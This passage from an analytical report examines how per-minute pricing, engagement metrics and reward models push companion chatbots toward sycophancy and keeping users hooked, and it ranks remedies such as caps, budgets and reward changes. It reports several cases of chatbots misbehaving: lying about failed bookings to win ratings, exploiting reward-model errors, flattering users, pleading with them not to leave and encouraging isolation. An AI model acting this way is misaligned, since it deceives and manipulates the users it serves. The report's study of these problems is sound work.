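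Strict rules may also send users to apps with fewer safeguards. After Character.AI restricted teenagers, small developers recruited its users on Reddit. Dennis Colley, who built HereHaven, told the Bureau, "I'm totally trying to capitalise on it," and said the app's core users were roughly 16 to 25. Minh Luong found OpenCharacter's first 10,000 users mainly by commenting on Reddit and paying a few TikTok influencers. These accounts show that some users moved, but not how many stopped using such apps or whether those who moved ended up worse off.

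SB 243 has no exemption for small companies. A single award of $1,000 would equal about ten months' revenue for a site like Seewa AI, which was making about $100 a month. But an injured user in California would have to sue a developer based in Paris to win it.

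## Which changes to prices, metrics and training could weaken the incentive?

The American state laws leave prices, metrics and reward models to the companies. A company could change any of these voluntarily, and a future law could require it to.

### Caps, falling prices, refunds and budgets

With a monthly spending cap, the seller earns nothing from any minute after a user reaches the cap. In the profit model, a company charges 10 cents a minute and spends 2 cents of that on computing. If it caps spending at $15 a month, a user reaches the cap after 150 minutes. The conversation may stop there until the next month, but if the user can keep talking for free, the company loses 2 cents on each further minute.

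When the chatbot lets people go (style A), users talk for 120 minutes a month and never reach the cap. When it hooks them (style B), they would talk for 192 minutes.

| Profit per user (invented numbers) | Style A, 90% retention | Style B, 85% retention | Style B, 92% retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cents a minute, no cap | $96.00 | $102.40 | $192.00 |
| $15 cap, conversation stops | $96.00 | $80.00 | $150.00 |
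| $15 cap, further talk is free | $96.00 | $74.40 | $139.50 |
| 10 cents for 100 minutes, then 4 cents | $84.00 | $65.60 | $123.00 |

At 85 percent retention, the cap makes style A the better choice, though a looser cap might not. If the conversation stops at the cap, hooks become profitable again once the cap is above $18 a month. If hooks keep customers longer, as in the last column, they are profitable under all of these prices.

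The model assumes every user is average, but a real cap would mostly affect the biggest spenders. At CarynAI's price of a dollar a minute, a $100 monthly cap would have ended paid conversation after 100 minutes, even for the fans who reportedly spent thousands of dollars in days. The company would lose whatever those fans spent above the cap, and some of them would lose something they enjoyed. The company could get around the cap by selling gifts or outfits that don't count toward it. It would also still earn more by coaxing a 60-minute user to talk for up to 100 minutes.

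A falling price per minute, like the one Ringly.io offers businesses, weakens the company's motive to prolong conversations because each extra minute brings in less profit. But it also makes longer conversations cheaper for the user. People cut their phone use sharply when Allcott and colleagues paid them to, so a price on time seems to restrain use, and a falling price weakens that restraint.

Refunds for regretted sessions would make hooks less profitable. Style B users talk for 72 more minutes a month than style A users, and if they claimed back the price of 10 of those minutes, style A would be more profitable. But refunds only work if people recognise that a session was a waste. Claude users who had adopted a false belief still tended to rate the conversation well, so few would ask for their money back. Some users would also claim refunds for sessions they had enjoyed, and a company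 could hide the refund form or let the character plead with users not to use it.

Budgets that users set in advance are supported by better evidence, because similar limits in the phone experiment cut use by 16 percent. If style A users cut back that much, the company's monthly earnings from each would drop from $9.60 to about $8.06, and retention would have to rise from 90 to 91.6 percent to make up the loss. A company could make the budget ineffective by setting a high default or letting users lift it in one tap, so the budget would have to be as hard to override as the phone limits were.

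### Measures that look further ahead

Changing the price doesn't stop a company from choosing models by conversation length. Chai chose them that way while it sold subscriptions. In *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns*, Hiniker, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose that companies never optimise chatbots for engagement or attachment metrics. They expect chatbots built to maximise time spent and return visits to become clingy and to bait users into arguments. A company that followed this rule would need another way to compare versions.

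A company could ask for ratings later. The simulated chatbot that lied about failed bookings was rewarded because users rated the conversation before finding out. Ratings given at the airport would have taught it not to lie. *RLHS* (2025) trains chatbots on feedback collected after simulating what happens once a conversation ends. Its theoretical analysis shows that hindsight generally makes feedback a better guide to what benefits the user. The method depends on a realistic simulation, and in real life some consequences never become visible to the person giving the rating. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) suggests interviewing real people some time after Claude has advised them.

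In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, ratings taken after each session favoured the sycophantic chatbot. A company that relied on those ratings would have released it and missed the drop in social satisfaction.

Such measures are expensive because they require many people. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that drop of 0.20 standard deviations, a company would need about 390 people per version, or about 6,300 for an effect a quarter as large. Almost 16 percent of the participants who had a chatbot missed at least one of the twelve sessions, even though the researchers were paying them. Ordinary users would drop out faster, and those who left might be the ones the chatbot had served worst.

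Training on these measures is even harder, because a company can't tell from one survey answer or one renewal which of hundreds of replies mattered. Chai's reward model seems to have needed about 26,000 examples. If a wellbeing model needed as many survey answers and one user in ten responded, the company would have to survey about 260,000 people. It could train a model to predict the answers from the chats, but the chatbot might then learn to exploit that model's mistakes, as version 12 of Meta's characters did with its reward model. Slow measures are more practical for deciding whether to block a release.

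A regret survey is more direct because users can say whether they would rather have stopped sooner. The company could still skew the results in its favor by asking right after an affectionate goodbye, or by asking only people who still use the app.

Measuring how often a chatbot lets people leave without a plea or a hook is much faster, because a company can do it with a day's logs. Flourish let them leave every time in the audit of companion apps, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes from this that manipulative goodbyes are a design choice. A chatbot could still score well by stalling before the user says goodbye. It could also score well by ending conversations too early, as Meta's assistant did after training on heart reactions, so the company would have to count premature goodbyes too.

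### What to keep out of the reward

A company can also leave session length and spending out of its training data. In Chai's month-long test, the reward model that ignored whether users kept writing retained them almost as well as the combined model, which included that signal, but its users would have sent about 15 percent fewer messages on day 30. That drop matters mainly to a company that charges by the message. A rule against training on this data is easy to evade, because staff can still pick fine-tuning examples from the chats of big spenders or keep whichever version wins an A/B test on minutes.

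Limiting the weight of user approval also has a measurable downside. When Meta gave hearts a weight of 0.1 instead of 0.3, it lost about two thirds of the gain in hearts but avoided most of the drop in helpfulness.

How much flattery this would remove depends on whose approval the company uses. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) examined three public collections of people's choices between replies and calculated how much more often people chose the more agreeable reply than the less agreeable one.

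| Source of the choices | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena (users of an open website) | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| HH-RLHF (crowdworkers) | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

Overall, the preference for agreement was weak and often strongest where agreement was appropriate. But when users were wrong about a moral or personal matter, voters on Chatbot Arena clearly favoured replies that agreed with them. This fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that users' ratings encourage more sycophancy than annotators' ratings do, although the three collections also differ in their prompts and models. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend recruiting more representative raters and rebalancing the data before training.

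Even perfect ratings might leave much of the problem in place. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three families of open models after each stage of training. Before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92 percent of what they were afterward. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Companies would therefore also have to check the example conversations used in fine-tuning. However, these models learned from fixed datasets, not from thumbs-up ratings in a live product, so the results don't rule out that the kind of signal OpenAI added to GPT-4o increases sycophancy.

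Another option is to count approval only when a reply is also helpful:

reward = 0.6h + 0.4a if h is at least 2.5, and 0.6h otherwise

Here h is a helpfulness score and a is predicted approval. Suppose an honest reply has h = 3 and a = 1, and a flattering one has h = 2 and a = 3. If approval always counts, the flattering reply scores 2.4 and the honest one 2.2. With the condition, the flattering reply scores only 1.2 because its approval no longer counts. The chatbot could still learn to write flattering replies that barely meet the condition, as the filtered chatbots in the earlier simulation learned from borderline cases.

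The condition also fails if the judge of helpfulness rewards flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model using automated judges instructed to emphasise values such as supportiveness and empathy. The model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than models whose judges were told to play those values down. The researchers chose these values because they were likely to increase inappropriate agreement, so the result shows a risk, not a typical effect.

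They also found that placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points across 14 models. A company could leave the profile out, but many people want a companion that remembers them.

### Less flattery, and what users make of it

Companies can also train against sycophancy directly. Anthropic found it in 9 percent of conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance, but in 25 percent of the ones about relationships. Claude gave in more often when people pushed back. Anthropic wrote practice scenarios based on that pattern, had Claude draft two replies to each, and had another copy of Claude grade them. On relationship questions, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. Other parts of the training had also changed, so Anthropic doesn't credit the scenarios with the whole improvement.

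Mohsin and Fox (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, split the reward into five parts, including factual correctness and resistance to pressure. This reduced one kind of sycophancy, agreeing with an answer the user hints at, by up to 17 points. Developers who can't retrain a model can change its instructions. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, found that telling a model not to be sycophantic helped moderately and sometimes backfired. Telling it to first consider how it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite brought sycophancy close to zero in six models. The extra reasoning makes each reply more expensive to generate.

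None of this work measured what users thought of the less sycophantic model, but two experiments suggest how they might respond. In one, Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try unlabeled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, and 54.6 percent most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best, not that its advice was more useful.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found no demand for more flattery than chatbots already provide. In the experiment, 1,500 people made economic and social decisions, some with help from an ordinary chatbot and some from a more sycophantic version. People rated the more sycophantic version 0.07 points less useful on a five-point scale and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, though the second result is statistically weak.

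The ordinary chatbot in that experiment was already sycophantic, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues had removed validating language from their neutral one. The results are compatible if people like some validation but tire of too much. If so, a company could cut excess flattery without losing much business, but it would probably lose some users if it removed all validation from conversations about their personal lives.

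### Benchmarks, audits and disclosure

A benchmark gives different models the same test so that outsiders can compare them. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses 660 prompts to detect manipulative behaviour, including sycophancy and attempts to retain the user. Such behaviour appeared in roughly half of conversations across 14 models, according to *AI Watchdog* (2026). *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) uses 368 prompts in which users seek companionship. All four models tested encouraged companionship more often than they set boundaries, and boundaries were rarer when the user seemed vulnerable. HumaneBench tested 15 models with 800 prompts, and only four kept their safeguards under pressure, according to Digital Watch's *New benchmark tests chatbot impact on well-being*.

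*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, October 2026) scored ten newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. A language model played the user for up to six turns, and another judged whether the chatbot had shown a particular behaviour.

| Behaviour | Conversations in which the models avoided it |
|---|---|
| Inviting the user to return or keep talking | 1.7% |
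| Using pet names or endearments | 13.3% |
| Encouraging social isolation | 23.3% |
| Excessive flattery or praise | 36.7% |

Each figure appears to come from 60 conversations (three scenarios, two age groups and ten models), so 1.7 percent would be one conversation. Across twelve behaviours that could foster emotional dependence, the models avoided the behaviour 35 percent of the time on average. Claude Sonnet 5 did best, at 59.7 percent.

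These scores are weak evidence of how often such replies occur in ordinary use. The simulated users deliberately pushed the chatbots toward the behaviour, and one instance was usually enough for a chatbot to fail. A friendly offer of more help may count the same as a plea to stay. In 83 percent of a sample of conversations, most of the outside experts who reviewed the conversation agreed with the automated judge. The researchers tested general models, but a companion app can make the same model behave very differently by giving it a character and a system prompt.

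Six turns may also be too few. In *Beyond Small Talk*, Kwok, Ning and colleagues (2026) varied the earlier conversation while keeping the user's current message equally personal. Models responded differently after a history of intimate disclosures, particularly in whether they challenged the user's view, and some of the difference lasted for several turns after the conversation became light again. For several behaviours, the models differed most consistently from human supporters when users pulled back from sharing. A benchmark that sends isolated prompts would miss these effects.

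Outside audits avoid some of these problems by testing the product people use. Rauh and colleagues recorded five companion apps during sign-up, before subscribing and after subscribing, so they could see what each app offered paying users. An auditor could also send each app the same set of goodbye messages and repeat the test after every major update. But an audit covers only the characters and conversations the auditor tries, and a company that trains on the published test could pass without changing much else.

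Companies could also publish what they reward their models for. Yang and colleagues could trace sycophancy to particular stages of training only because the developers had released intermediate versions and most of the data. A regulator with a list of a company's reward signals and A/B test metrics could check whether they included minutes or spending. The list would help users less than regulators, since people who recognise manipulation still report being influenced by it, as *AI Watchdog* notes. A company might also describe its reward as "user satisfaction" without saying that it infers satisfaction from time spent.

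### Acting alone

A company that adopts these changes alone may lose users to one that doesn't. In the profit model, a fall in retention from 90 to 89 percent cuts a subscriber's value by 9 percent. In a survey of chatbot users in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), more than four in five respondents already used at least two chatbots, and switching took little more than opening another browser tab. Leaving a companion chatbot is harder because users lose the character and their shared history. Even so, small developers quickly recruited some of the teenagers whom Character.AI had restricted.

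So far, competition doesn't seem to have pushed general assistants toward more flattery over time. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. All of them favoured the user's initial leaning, but this tendency has grown only slightly since 2024, and the growth could be due to chance. People in their experiment also preferred GPT-5.2 to the older GPT-4o by about 5 percentage points, a larger effect than that of extra sycophancy. A company with a better model can probably flatter people less without losing them. The conversations were about decisions such as investing and sharing money, though, so these findings may not apply to companion apps, which compete on closeness.

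Letting users choose a chatbot's style won't solve the problem if most pick the sycophantic one. A law that applied the same spending cap or training rule to every company would remove the disadvantage of adopting one before competitors do, at least among the companies it could reach.

### Which remedies have the strongest evidence

| Rank | Remedy | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
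| 1 | Budgets users set and can't easily lift | Randomised experiment with about 2,000 phone users | Tested on social media and browsers |
| 2 | Less weight on user approval | Live test of Meta's assistant at three weights | A reward model judged helpfulness |
| 3 | Training against sycophancy | Lower rates in Claude Opus 4.7 and in laboratory tests | Effects on users unmeasured |
| 4 | Keeping conversation length out of the reward | Chai's month-long randomised test | Measured retention, not wellbeing |
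| 5 | Wellbeing checks before release | Three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues | Shows what a check could catch, not how companies would respond |
| 6 | Benchmarks, audits and disclosure | Tests that detect manipulative replies | Detection alone leaves the incentive in place |
| 7 | Spending caps, falling prices and refunds | The profit model | Invented numbers and fixed user behaviour |

The remedies in the last row most directly change what a company earns from another minute. A company that charges by the minute could test a cap by applying it to a random half of its new users, then comparing models trained on each half's chats.
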